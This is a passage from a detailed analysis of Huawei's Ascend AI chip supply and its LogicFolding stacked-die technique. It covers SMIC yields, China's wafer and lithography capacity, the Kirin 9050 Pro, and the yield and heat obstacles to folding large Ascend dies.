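| 0.50 | 4% | 14% | 3 | 19 |

Each Ascend package takes two dies, so in the middle row a wafer supplies 7 packages with large dies or 25 with small ones. The small-die package has only 60% as much logic silicon, but a wafer of small dies yields about twice as much working silicon in total. On a clean process, it would yield only about 40% more. This makes Epoch AI's explanation for the smaller dies convincing.

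The formula underestimates how many large dies are usable, for two reasons. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies defect-free than random scatter would. Huawei also sells 950PR chips with some cores switched off, so many dies with a defect in one core still end up in a product. Only Huawei and SMIC know how much higher the usable share is than the table's yields.

Companies and analysts have said little about actual yields. Krishnamurthy expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its tightly packed wiring, but based that prediction on the chip's structure, not a count of good dies. Caixin quotes He as saying that the yield of the Kirin 2026, the first folded phone chip, is already slightly better than its predecessor's. If so, N+3 has matured since late 2025, because a chip with two layers has more ways to fail. But He gave no percentage, and a phone die's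 yield is weak evidence for the yield of a die three times its size.

### The TSMC dies are running out

SMIC has not yet had to supply every Ascend die, because Huawei got roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo in 2024. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that would be about 50,000 wafers. With the low defect density in the table's top row, they would contain about 2 million good dies the size of those in the 910C, enough for a million packages.

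Epoch AI estimates that from late 2024 to the end of 2025 Huawei produced about 300,000 of the single-die 910B and 610,000 of the two-die 910C, which together used about 1.5 million dies. If nearly all of these came from TSMC, roughly half a million TSMC dies remained for 2026. If SMIC made a larger share, more remained. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the rest during 2026. The Ascend 960 will therefore be the first generation to launch without this reserve, and every chip Huawei sells from then on will need wafers from China.

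### How many advanced wafers China can make

Estimates of China's capacity trace back to a few press reports with unnamed sources. The most cited is a February 2026 Nikkei article, which put current output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers and the target at 100,000 in one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) adds a goal of another 500,000 by 2030. Neither summary states the period, but Tom's Hardware takes the figures as monthly, the industry's usual unit. It also cites a UBS estimate that China's capacity at 22/28 nm and below is 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. Since this includes much coarser processes than 7 nm, a figure below 20,000 for the advanced part is plausible.

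These numbers look like more than Ascend alone needs. At 25 packages per wafer, a million Ascend 950s would take 40,000 wafers a year, or about 3,300 a month. At the worst defect density in the table, they would take about 8,600 a month. But Huawei's phones need the same process. Under the middle assumption, a wafer yields about 310 good dies the size of the Kirin 9030, so ten million phones use about 32,000 wafers, enough to make 800,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, and their chips compete with Ascend for SMIC's machines.

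Expansion plans are harder to verify than current output. In August 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. The report also described three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, one starting by the end of 2025 and two in 2026, whose combined capacity could exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines at the time. Half a year later, however, Tom's Hardware, drawing on Nikkei, described the Huawei-linked firms PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao as still building pilot lines and development capacity. It is unclear whether these are the plants the Financial Times meant. Pilot lines are used to get a process working, and volume production can be years away.

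Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is further along. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions output of several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. That spreads the risk for Huawei, because a second factory can eventually make compatible dies. It also opens the process to Huawei's competitors, and Ahmad and Wagner name Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon as likely beneficiaries.

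SMIC has little idle capacity in the meantime. In August 2026, SMIC reported using 93.7% of its capacity and Hua Hong reported using 102.8%, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). These percentages cover all processes, most of them old, so they do not show how full the advanced lines are, but they suggest that SMIC cannot easily take machines from its older products. Any large increase in Ascend wafers has to come from new equipment, better yields or fewer Kirin chips.

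### Keeping the machines running

SMIC developed N+3 with equipment it bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, 3DTested reports. The lithography machines come from ASML and need spare parts and regular adjustment by specialists. A bill in the US Congress would stop ASML from selling new machines to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT or servicing the ones they have, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Losing service could hurt N+3 sooner than losing new machines would. A machine that has drifted by a few nanometres may still print coarse layers well, but it starts to misplace the cuts in a multipatterned layer.

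To guard against this, China is building its own immersion machines. In July 2026, Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By the end of that month, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that customers had the first five and were testing them for 28 nm production. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC had been testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a related company, since September 2025.

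Five machines are few compared with the 130 a year that *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives for ASML. They are also well behind technically, and All About Industries compares them to a system ASML introduced in 2008. A machine good enough for 28 nm cannot simply take over the critical layers of N+3, where several exposures have to match. It could still help Ascend indirectly by printing the coarser upper layers or older products, which would free ASML machines for the difficult work.

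James reports that Chinese suppliers are much stronger in etching and deposition. This helps SMIC, whose self-aligned patterning forms fine lines by depositing films and etching them away. Some of the extra steps in multipatterning therefore use equipment that China can increasingly build itself.

### China's own EUV effort

An EUV machine would remove much of this burden, because a single exposure can print lines that take a DUV machine two or four rounds of patterning. China has an EUV prototype, but James reported in August 2026 that it had not produced any chips.

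In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source for an EUV machine and claimed that 90% of the light source's parts were Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company lists an output above 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous operation for this type of light source. *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (EconoTimes, 2026) cautions that these are the company's own specifications and that the model on display may have been a different one. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. At 15 watts, the same exposure would take about 17 times as long, and the machine would process too few wafers to be commercially useful.

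Besides enough power, a complete EUV machine needs a vacuum and extremely smooth mirrors to guide the light, because air and glass absorb EUV. The foundry then has to develop a process around the machine. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

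Epoch AI is less pessimistic, saying only that Chinese machines are unlikely before 2030. The company's staff expect mass production of the light source in three to five years, or late 2029 at the earliest. By then Huawei should already have finished designing the Ascend 980, which is due in 2029.

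## How does LogicFolding shorten the paths that signals travel?

Since SMIC can shrink its transistors only slowly, Huawei is trying to improve its chips by shortening the wires between transistors. Signals on shorter wires arrive sooner and take less energy to send, so the same transistors can run faster or at a lower voltage. LogicFolding shortens the wires by spreading one circuit over two stacked layers of silicon. Huawei first used it in the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor it had previously called the Kirin 2026. The chip came out in a folding phone on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance*).

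Most of what is known about the method comes from Huawei's chip chief, Tingbo He. She published her paper on Tau scaling on 25 May 2026, revised it on 3 July and published a second paper, about heat, on 4 September. Since then, reviewers have tested the chip and cut it open.

### Progress measured in time

In the May paper, Tingbo He argues that shrinking transistors was only ever a means of saving time. Smaller transistors switch faster, and signals in denser circuits have less far to go. She proposes to measure the time itself, as a delay τ (tau), at four layers:

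- Transistor: the time one transistor takes to switch, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).
- Circuit: the time a signal takes to pass through a chain of transistors and the wires between them.
- Chip: the time the chip takes to compute a result and to fetch data from memory.
- System: the time that messages between chips take, which can add up to about a second for a whole job in a data centre.

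τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system), where the delay at each layer includes the delays below it and whatever that layer adds. He does not specify f, so nobody can calculate a chip's total τ. The formula mainly expresses a wish that engineers at all four layers work on the same quantity.

From one generation to the next, the delay is supposed to shrink by a factor α:

τ(n+1) = τ(n)/α

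He Tingbo puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving vehicles and up to 10 for AI. A delay of 100 nanoseconds in a phone would fall to 77 after one year and 59 after two. In May she wrote that production experience indicated these values. The July version of her paper presents them as expectations for the next decade, according to *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026), which translates the revised paper and lists the changes.

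That correction matters because the rule can't be tested without a value for α. Moore's law, the observation that transistor density doubles about every two years, could be checked against real chips because it included a rate. Huawei's plans suggest that α = 1.3 is ambitious. The May paper's schedule has the fastest Kirin core going from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, a gain of 29% in three years. An α of 1.3 would require roughly that gain every year, so faster memory access and more parallel work would have to supply the rest.

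### Why a shorter wire saves so much time

LogicFolding acts mainly on the circuit layer, where much of the delay comes from wires. To send a signal, a transistor has to charge the whole wire to a new voltage. The wire's resistance slows the flow of charge, and its capacitance determines how much charge it needs. Both grow with length. If each micrometre has resistance r and capacitance c, a wire of length L has resistance rL and capacitance cL. On average, the charge crosses only half the wire, so the delay is about

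t = ½ × rL × cL = ½rcL².

A wire twice as long is therefore four times as slow. To avoid this, designers break long wires into pieces and place a buffer, a small circuit that sends the signal on at full strength, between them. With k pieces and a delay of b per buffer, the total is

t = rcL²/(2k) + kb.

More buffers reduce the first term and increase the second. At the value of k that minimizes delay, the delay is L√(2rcb), which grows only in proportion to length. But every buffer takes up area and uses energy.

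He reports that folding shortened the wires in a representative Kirin core by about 30%. Shortening a wire by 30% cuts its delay by about half if it is unbuffered (0.7² = 0.49) and by 30% if it is well buffered. Yet the maximum clock speed rose only 13%, from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz.

Wires are only part of the path a signal travels. A digital circuit stores its bits in flip-flops. At each tick of the clock, signals leave one row of flip-flops, pass through logic gates and must reach the next row before the following tick. The slowest of these routes, called the critical path, sets the clock speed. The time between ticks is 364 picoseconds at 2.75 GHz and 323 at 3.1 GHz, a saving of 41 picoseconds on the new chip. If making the wires 30% shorter accounts for the whole saving, wires made up about 38% of the original critical path's delay if they had buffers and about 22% if they had none. The gates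 are no faster than before because the manufacturing process is the same. Once designers have sped up the slowest path, another path that folding helps less becomes the slowest.

Shorter wires may not account for all of the 13%. The clock signal reaches some flip-flops slightly later than others, and designers have to leave a safety margin for this difference, called skew. He says that adjusting the skew after manufacture raised performance by more than 5% on its own. Huawei could presumably have made that adjustment on a flat chip too.

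### Splitting a circuit between two wafers

Folding a square block of circuitry onto two layers of equal size halves its footprint and shrinks each side to √0.5, or 71%, of its former length. Wires that cross the block become 29% shorter. Some wires shorten much more, because two gates from opposite ends of the block can now lie directly above each other.

The two layers begin as separate wafers, and production then runs roughly as follows:

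1. The factory builds transistors and wiring on both wafers as usual and finishes each with a flat surface full of tiny copper pads.
2. It turns one wafer over, so that the wired sides face each other, and aligns the pads to within half a micrometre.
3. It presses the wafers together and heats them until the facing pads join. This is hybrid bonding.
4. It connects the stack to the outside through vertical copper channels in the lower layer, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and later saws the stack into dies.

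The pads in the Kirin are 1.5 micrometres apart, which allows about 444,000 per square millimetre, compared with 625 for solder bumps 40 micrometres apart. Over the whole chip, the pad density comes to about 54 million bonds, consistent with the more than 50 million Huawei cited at an October briefing, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. Only about five million carry signals, and the others presumably deliver power or serve as spares.

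To judge the spacing of the bonds, He uses what she calls the gear ratio, which is the pitch of the bonds divided by the pitch of the wires in the top metal layer. In the Kirin, the bonds are 1.5 micrometres apart and the top wires are 720 nanometres apart, so the ratio is about 2.1. At a high ratio, there are many wires for each bond, and signals have to detour sideways to reach a free one, which uses up part of the distance that folding saved. According to He, folding is worthwhile below a ratio of about 3 and ideal near 1, where every wire would have a bond within reach. In her September paper, she plans a bond pitch of 1 micrometre for the 2027 Kirin and 720 nanometres within three years, which would bring the ratio to 1 if the pitch of the top wires stays the same.

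Moving between layers also takes time, since every bond and via has some resistance and capacitance. He therefore requires folding to save more time, through shorter wires and better use of silicon, than the vertical links add. Suppose a path crosses between the layers twice and each crossing adds 5 picoseconds. If folding saves 40 picoseconds of wire delay, the path becomes 30 picoseconds faster. A short path that saves only 8 picoseconds becomes 2 picoseconds slower and should stay on one layer. According to He, folding already meets this condition for critical paths in phone chips and for memory.

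On-chip memory, or SRAM, benefits because its cells sit in a grid and share long wires along each row and column. Splitting the grid between the two layers shortens these wires, and SRAM operating frequency rose by more than 40%, according to He. She also reports that the network linking the parts of the chip takes up 55% less area now that it runs through both layers.

The vertical channels (TSVs) also take up room. Bùi writes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the Chinese hardware reviewers Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip and counted about 80,000 TSVs. Designers have to keep transistors away from each one, which takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area. He gives a failure rate below 100 per million for these channels. If this applies to each TSV, a chip with 80,000 of them could have up to eight bad ones, so it needs spares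 and a way to switch to them. He says that repairs fix 99.9% of failures and that yield with this redundancy is close to 100%. That figure makes sense for the TSVs, but it cannot be the yield of the finished chip, because the dies still have the defects of SMIC's N+3 process.

Designing such a chip is harder than designing a flat one. Two wafers from different batches differ more than two spots on the same wafer, so the transistors on one layer may be slightly faster than those on the other. This disrupts the timing of any path that uses both layers. Commercial design software is also built for flat circuits. Huawei has written preliminary tools, but He calls better tools the most important investment of the next decade. Huawei has been deliberately cautious with the first folded Kirin, folding only selected critical paths.

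### What the density figure means

By He's count, the Kirin's transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm² in one generation. She calls this a 55% increase, although the two numbers give 53.5%, the figure Huawei used in October. She writes that the gain would previously have taken three years of shrinking transistors.

But this density is per square millimetre of footprint, which now contains two layers of silicon. Photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of identical size, about 120.65 mm² each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The previous chip in that comparison had a single die of 122 mm², so Huawei now uses almost twice as much silicon per chip. Spread over both layers, 238 MTr per square millimetre of footprint comes to 119 MTr per square millimetre of silicon, about a quarter less than before, so folding fits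 more transistors into a phone without increasing the number made from each wafer.

Huawei's density figure of 238 is roughly 175 by the industry's usual count, compared with 224 for TSMC's N3P. 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026), an article about a report by the investment research firm Bernstein, puts the Kirin's density close to that of TSMC's first 3 nm process. That comparison probably mixes the two counting methods.

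### Less power at equal performance

Huawei can use the time it saves to raise the clock speed, or it can keep performance constant and lower the voltage, which makes transistors slower but saves energy. The 13% gain in clock speed and the 41% gain in efficiency come from these separate uses, so the chip does not achieve both at once.

The May paper reported a 41% improvement in "power efficiency" for the fastest core but gave no test conditions. In July, according to ZeR0, He changed this to 41% less power at equal performance and added that the 13% higher clock applies at room temperature and 1.1 volts. The July claim is stronger, because a chip that is 41% more efficient uses only 29% less power for the same work (1/1.41 = 0.71). To use 41% less power, it would have to be 69% more efficient (1/0.59 = 1.69).

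For the comparison, Huawei lowered the Kirin 2026 from 1.1 to 0.9 volts at 25°C until it matched the older Kirin 9030 Pro. *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reports the same conditions and a 5.6% drop in power density, the power per unit of area. According to *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚* (羊城晚报, 2026), the chip's area also shrank by 37.5%. That figure must refer to the processor core, since the die in the photographs is about as large as its predecessor. The smaller area explains why power density fell so little, because 59% of the power in 62.5% of the area gives 94.4% of the old density.

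The September paper also compares other parts of the chip. The neural processing unit (NPU) runs AI models, the GPU draws graphics, and the digital signal processor (DSP) handles streams such as audio and radio signals. All changes in the table are relative to the flat Kirin 9030 Pro at equal performance. Blank cells mark figures missing from accounts of the paper.

| Part of the chip | Clock | Voltage | Power | Power density |
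|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU, at 29 trillion operations per second | −63% | 0.85 to 0.55 V | −66% | −73% |
| GPU, at 61 frames per second | | about 0.2 V lower | −58% | |
| Fastest CPU core | −9% | 1.1 to 0.9 V | −41% | −5.6% |
| DSP | | | −25% | +24% |

LogicFolding saves power by shortening a chip's wires. Reportedly, switching accounts for about 90% of a phone chip's power, and wires at advanced nodes have more capacitance than transistors. Wires in a typical core of the folded Kirin are about 20% shorter, and some on critical paths are up to 70% shorter. In one block, the clock wiring shrank by 28%, and the number of clock buffers fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

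The 20% here is less than the 30% in the May and July papers. He may have measured different cores, but 20% fits the processor core better, because reducing its footprint to 62.5% of the original area makes each side 79% as long. Wires across the core should therefore be about 21% shorter.

Her numbers suggest that the direct effect of shorter wires explains only part of the power savings. Switching power is proportional to CV²f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock frequency. In the CPU core, lowering the voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts multiplies power by 0.67, and a 9% slower clock multiplies it by 0.91. Together they give 0.61, while the measured value is 0.59, so the lower capacitance of shorter wires accounts for a further reduction of only about 3%. This estimate is rough because not all power is switching power, but it indicates that shorter wires help the CPU mostly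 by saving time, which lets Huawei lower the voltage. Tian Feng, who runs a Chinese technology think tank, also told Shanghai Securities News that lower voltage accounts for at least half of the saving.

Much of the NPU's gain comes from additional hardware. To do the same work at 37% of the old clock speed, it has to do 2.7 times as much per clock cycle. According to Tian, Huawei replaced one large and two small NPU cores with four large ones. If power falls to 34% and power density to 27%, the NPU's footprint must also have grown by about a quarter, and it now extends over two layers. Spreading work over many slow units saves energy on any chip, folded or flat, as long as the designer can afford the silicon. At full speed, the new NPU reaches 70 trillion operations per second, 141% more than its predecessor.

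The CPU core benefits less because its tasks mostly have to run one after another, so extra cores cannot make up for a slower clock.

### Does stacking make the chip too hot?

Engineers had expected heat to be the main problem with folding, because two active layers produce heat under one surface and the lower layer's heat has to escape through the upper one. Overheated chips slow down and wear out sooner.

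The answer He gives is that a folded chip produces less heat and that Huawei arranges it so that hot areas do not lie on top of one another. In the July version, she adds that the designers avoided folding circuits that use a lot of power. Her results include a failure in which the folded DSP used 25% less power but shrank by 40%, so each square millimetre ran hotter than in the flat design. She reports that the 2027 Kirin corrects this, using 47% less power than the flat version at a lower power density.

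All of this assumes equal performance, but a buyer may prefer more speed. At 3.1 GHz and 1.1 volts, the folded CPU core would use roughly 9% more power than the old one at 2.75 GHz, if its capacitance fell by the 3% estimated above. Because it has 62.5% of the footprint, its power density would be about 1.7 times as high. He Tingbo concedes the principle, writing in May that tau is "a time law, not a joule law". A designer who uses all the saved time for speed saves no energy. The Kirin runs cool because Huawei used much of the saved time to lower the voltage.

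Power measurements can't show whether the chip stays cool in use, because that depends on how hot its hottest spots get during long, heavy work. 雷峰网 notes that hot spots and sustained performance still need testing.

### What independent tests found

Geekerwan tested the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate XT2 folding phone. At the same clock frequency, its CPU used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's, according to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). Huawei reported a 41% saving with a 9% slower clock. Adjusting for the slower clock leaves a saving of about 35%, which agrees well with Geekerwan's result.

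The speed gain also showed in Geekbench 7, a standard processor test, where the chip scored 1,813 points on one core and 8,159 on all cores, up 14% and 20% from the Kirin 9030 Pro. Apple's A17 Pro from 2023 scored 2,725 and 7,784, so the new Kirin was ahead on all cores but a third behind on a single core. The Kirin's scores may be too low, because the test did not yet support Huawei's operating system properly, the phone limited clock speeds, and a thin folding phone is hard to cool. 快科技 puts the chip's true performance 10 to 15% higher. Bernstein estimated that Huawei had reduced its gap to Apple from about four years to three, but considered yield and heat unsolved problems for mass production.

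These tests show that the new chip is better, but not how much of the improvement comes from folding. 快科技 reports that the CPU's internal design changed little, so folding is a plausible main cause of the CPU's gains. According to 雷峰网, Huawei attributes the whole chip's gains to a combination of folding, a new architecture and other improvements.

### Is LogicFolding new?

Chipmakers have stacked dies for years, and several critics think Huawei has only renamed the technique. Hutcheson (2026) wrote in a TechInsights note, *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, that "there's little new here". According to Shanghai Securities News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called LogicFolding a major breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which had worked on such methods for nearly ten years. Caixin Global (2026) names TSMC's 3D Fabric and Intel's Foveros as precedents, and Intel's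 Lakefield as a stacked chip that failed.

Huawei's reply is that it divides the circuit more finely. He argues in the July paper that the vertical links in earlier stacked chips were so far apart that designers had to assign whole functional blocks to one die or the other by hand. With a gear ratio below 3, software can assign each standard cell to a layer. To the designer, the two layers then behave like a single circuit with an extra layer of wiring. Building the second layer of transistors directly on top of the first would in principle allow an even finer division, but He rejects this method for now because the heat needed to make the upper transistors damages the lower ones.

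The physical evidence supports this reply only in part. According to Bùi, the upper die contains the computing circuits, while the lower one has the caches (small, fast memories), the input and output circuits and the clock generators. The most similar design is AMD's 3D V-Cache, which also bonds extra cache to a processor. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input and output circuits, and asks how much logic Huawei has really stacked.

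However, Geekerwan found that every major block extends over both dies, rather than sitting whole on one of them. In the fastest CPU core, most of the arithmetic circuits are on the top die, and the first two levels of cache lie directly beneath the circuits that load and store data. The core uses these caches constantly, so the route to them often limits the clock speed. Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chips, named this route as a typical critical path that folding shortens. The five million signal links also suggest that the chip is divided more finely than an ordinary cache stack, which should need only thousands, although the count is Huawei's own.

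The teardown shows that each block is divided, with logic on the upper layer and memory on the lower. It does not show cell-by-cell division, in which the gates of a single logic path are spread over both layers. Some of the selected paths may be divided that way, but die photographs would be unlikely to reveal it. For now, the cell-by-cell method is a better description of Huawei's goal than of most of the Kirin 9050 Pro.

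Placing mostly memory on the lower layer helps because caches run cooler than arithmetic circuits and can use an older process. Bùi and IT之家 report that the upper die appears to come from SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one from N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. If so, each folded Kirin needs about the same area of N+3 wafer as before, plus an equal area of N+2, which is older and easier to make.

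In October, Qualcomm, the American phone-chip designer, agreed to license the patents behind LogicFolding, according to a Huawei spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026). Bloomberg thinks the deal helps validate Huawei's chipmaking. However, the deal is weak evidence that LogicFolding is new, because it is part of a broad patent exchange that also covers 5G, AI services and optical links, and large companies often sign such exchanges to avoid lawsuits.

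## When will Ascend chips use LogicFolding, and why are large chips harder to fold?

The first Ascend with LogicFolding should be the Ascend 990, around 2030. Tingbo He gave that date in the May paper, and the July revision kept it, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. The 960, 970 and 980 come earlier, so none of the chips on the September roadmap should use LogicFolding.

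The September keynote seems to contradict this, because it describes the 970 and 980 as doubling their computing specifications with the help of the Tau law. But folding is only one application of that law. Huawei (2026) presented the law in May as a principle for "both semiconductors and electronic systems" and named LogicFolding as an example of the technologies based on it. For AI, He's paper adds a network protocol called Unified Bus, an optical link called Hi-ONE and a new package arrangement called 3D Folding. Unified Bus needs no folded silicon. She writes that it cuts the time a chip needs to reach memory elsewhere in the system from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds. The keynote text in Caijing covers both Unified Bus and Hi-ONE but does not connect LogicFolding with the 970 or 980.

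The May paper is less clear about the 990. He first lists it with the 910C and 950 among the chips that rely on "mature techniques" until about 2030, then in the next sentence names it as the chip that introduces folding. Both can be true if the 990 consists of several dies side by side and only some of their circuits are folded, as in the first folded Kirin. The mature techniques also include stacking dies with solder bumps or coarser hybrid bonding, so Epoch AI goes further than the paper when it writes that no Ascend before 2030 will use 3D stacking. An Ascend 980 with extra cache bonded under its logic would fit He's description.

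Huawei has not publicly changed the date since July. Its September paper on heat and its October briefing were about phone chips, and 雷峰网's account of the briefing gives no new date for Ascend. The date also fits a schedule of one generation a year, with the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030. Bringing the 960 forward has not changed that schedule, because the 970 is still due in 2028.

Huawei's experience with phone chips suggests that an earlier date would be difficult. 每经网's *从回归到持续迭代* (2026) reports that Xu Songyu said in October that the Kirin team had begun exploring folding four years earlier, with no tools, workflow or method. An Ascend team can reuse much of that work but has to apply it to a chip that is several times larger and uses far more power.

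### Two good layers instead of one

A larger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Kirin die, which implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, only about 12.5% of 800 mm² dies would work. Dies of that size are close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece. A folded chip needs two working layers, so the yields multiply. About 49% of the phone stacks would work (0.70²), but only 1.6% of the large ones (0.125²).

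An 800 mm² layer is an extreme case, since the logic dies in the Ascend 950 measure about 400 mm². The table adds the 400 mm² size and shows how many working stacks Huawei would get from two 300 mm wafers, before bonding losses.

| Area of each layer | Yield of one layer | Yield of an untested stack | Working stacks from two wafers, untested | Working stacks from two wafers, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
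| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 225 | 321 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12.5% | 18 | 50 |
| 800 mm² | 12.5% | 1.6% | 1 | 8 |

In this calculation, folding the circuit of a flat 800 mm² die into two 400 mm² layers doesn't change the yield, because the same total area is exposed to defects. Yield falls when Huawei uses the second layer to add circuitry, and adding circuitry is the main reason to fold an AI chip.

The last column shows the effect of testing before bonding. For the Kirin, Huawei bonds whole wafers and saws them afterwards, so a good die often ends up on a bad one. The alternative is to saw one wafer first, test its dies and place only the good ones over good positions on the other wafer. With 400 mm² layers, this nearly triples the output. But the bonding machine then has to align each die separately, and sawing creates dust that can ruin the bond. Testing is also difficult, because a layer that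 holds half the gates of a logic path cannot run that path by itself. A layer that contains only memory is much easier to test, so the Kirin's arrangement of logic above and cache below would suit Ascend better than dividing the circuit between layers cell by cell.

Spare circuits may help even more. Suppose identical cores fill three quarters of a stack with two 400 mm² layers, the cores share the circuits in the remaining quarter, and Huawei can sell the chip with two cores switched off. The stack has 2.08 fatal defects on average. There is a 59% chance that none hits the shared quarter and a 79% chance that at most two hit the cores, so 47% of stacks are usable, compared with 12.5% if every circuit had to work. For two 800 mm² layers, the same assumptions give 14% instead of 1.6%. Huawei already sells the 950PR with four or eight of its 36 matrix cores unused, so the 1.6% is best treated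 as a worst case.

Bonding also causes losses. At the Kirin's bond spacing, a 400 mm² layer would have about 178 million bonds, over three times as many as the phone chip. Spare connections can replace single bonds that fail at random, but they help less when a speck of dust holds the two surfaces apart. A gap a tenth of a millimetre wide breaks about 3,500 neighbouring bonds, and a larger die is more likely to contain such a gap.

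Huawei can use phone chips to reduce these losses before Ascend needs the process. According to 每经网, the company has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023. Only the newest of those chips are folded, but if folding spreads to the rest of the range, the bonding line will process tens of millions of small chips, which are easier to fold, before it handles large ones.

### Heat and current

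Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds. Spread over the Kirin's footprint of about 121 mm², 10 watts is a power density of 0.08 W/mm². If an Ascend package used 600 watts in two 400 mm² logic dies, its power density would be 0.75 W/mm², about nine times as high. Adding a second layer that used as much power would double that to 1.5 W/mm². Data centres can use liquid cooling, unlike phones, but heat from one layer would still have to pass through the other to reach the coolant.

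In the July paper, as translated by ZeR0, He calls heat a key challenge. Huawei kept the folded Kirin cool mainly by lowering its voltage, but it also avoided folding high-power circuits. That will be harder with Ascend. A phone chip has plenty of other circuits to fold, but in an AI chip the arithmetic units take up much of the die and use much of the power, so folding only the other circuits would gain little.

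Huawei could instead run the folded chip more slowly. If it doubled the silicon, lowered the voltage from 0.9 to 0.7 volts and ran the clock 25% slower, each operation would use about 40% less energy. The chip would do 1.5 times as much work, and its total power would fall by about 9%. The Kirin's neural processor saves energy in much the same way. But because the Ascend would need twice the silicon, each wafer would deliver 25% less computing power. Huawei is short of wafers, so this would be a poor choice unless customers care more about electricity use or the number of packages.

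Better cooling would widen the range of chips that can be folded. An unnamed brokerage analyst quoted in 经济观察报's *华为更新韬定律论文* (2026) expects TSMC's combined diamond and liquid cooling to reach mass production in 2028 or 2029, and considers Huawei ahead in cooling and folded-package design. The article gives no measurements to support that ranking, and Huawei has not shown a folded chip running at hundreds of watts.

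Delivering power to the stack is a related problem. Current is power divided by voltage, so at 0.9 volts a phone chip needs about 11 amperes and a 600-watt Ascend about 670. Even a resistance of 0.05 milliohms would lower the Ascend's voltage by 33 millivolts, nearly 4% of the supply, and turn 22 watts into heat before the current reached a transistor. The same resistance would lower the phone chip's voltage by about half a millivolt. Current for the far layer has to pass through the near one in vertical copper channels, which leave less room for transistors. Lowering the voltage to save energy makes this worse, because the same power then requires more current.

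### Matching the layers and designing across them

According to He, the mismatch between two bonded wafers causes the most trouble for the clock and for hold time. If a signal arrives too late, the chip can still work at a slower clock speed, but a signal that arrives too early overwrites a bit that the receiving flip-flop has not yet stored, and slowing the clock does not help. A path that starts on a fast layer and ends on a slow one can fail this way even if each layer works perfectly.

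The slower layer also limits the speed of the stack. If one wafer in ten is slow and the factory pairs wafers at random, 19% of the pairs include at least one slow wafer. The factory could measure the wafers and match them by speed, but it would have to hold more stock. He proposes spare circuits, adjustment after manufacture and design checks that account for these differences.

Those checks need software that is still unfinished. For full folding, He wants tools that assign each cell to a layer, place all the cells in one volume and calculate the timing of paths that cross the bond. Twenty cells can be split between two layers in about a million ways (2²⁰), and a large chip has hundreds of millions of cells, so the software has to find good divisions without trying them all. Each choice also affects heat, the position of the vertical channels and the tolerance for mismatched wafers.

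Chinese software companies are starting to fill the gap. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reports that Empyrean Technology has introduced Argus, a tool for the physical verification of 3D chips, and that researchers at Peking University have built a prototype that uses a "true-3D" approach and is said to be compatible with LogicFolding. Physical verification checks whether a finished layout obeys the factory's rules. By then, each cell has already been assigned to a layer, so Argus does not solve the problem He considers most important. The university's prototype may come closer to solving it, but a commercial tool has to give reliable results on complete chips. Analysts told Cao that Chinese suppliers will still find it hard to catch up with their American rivals.

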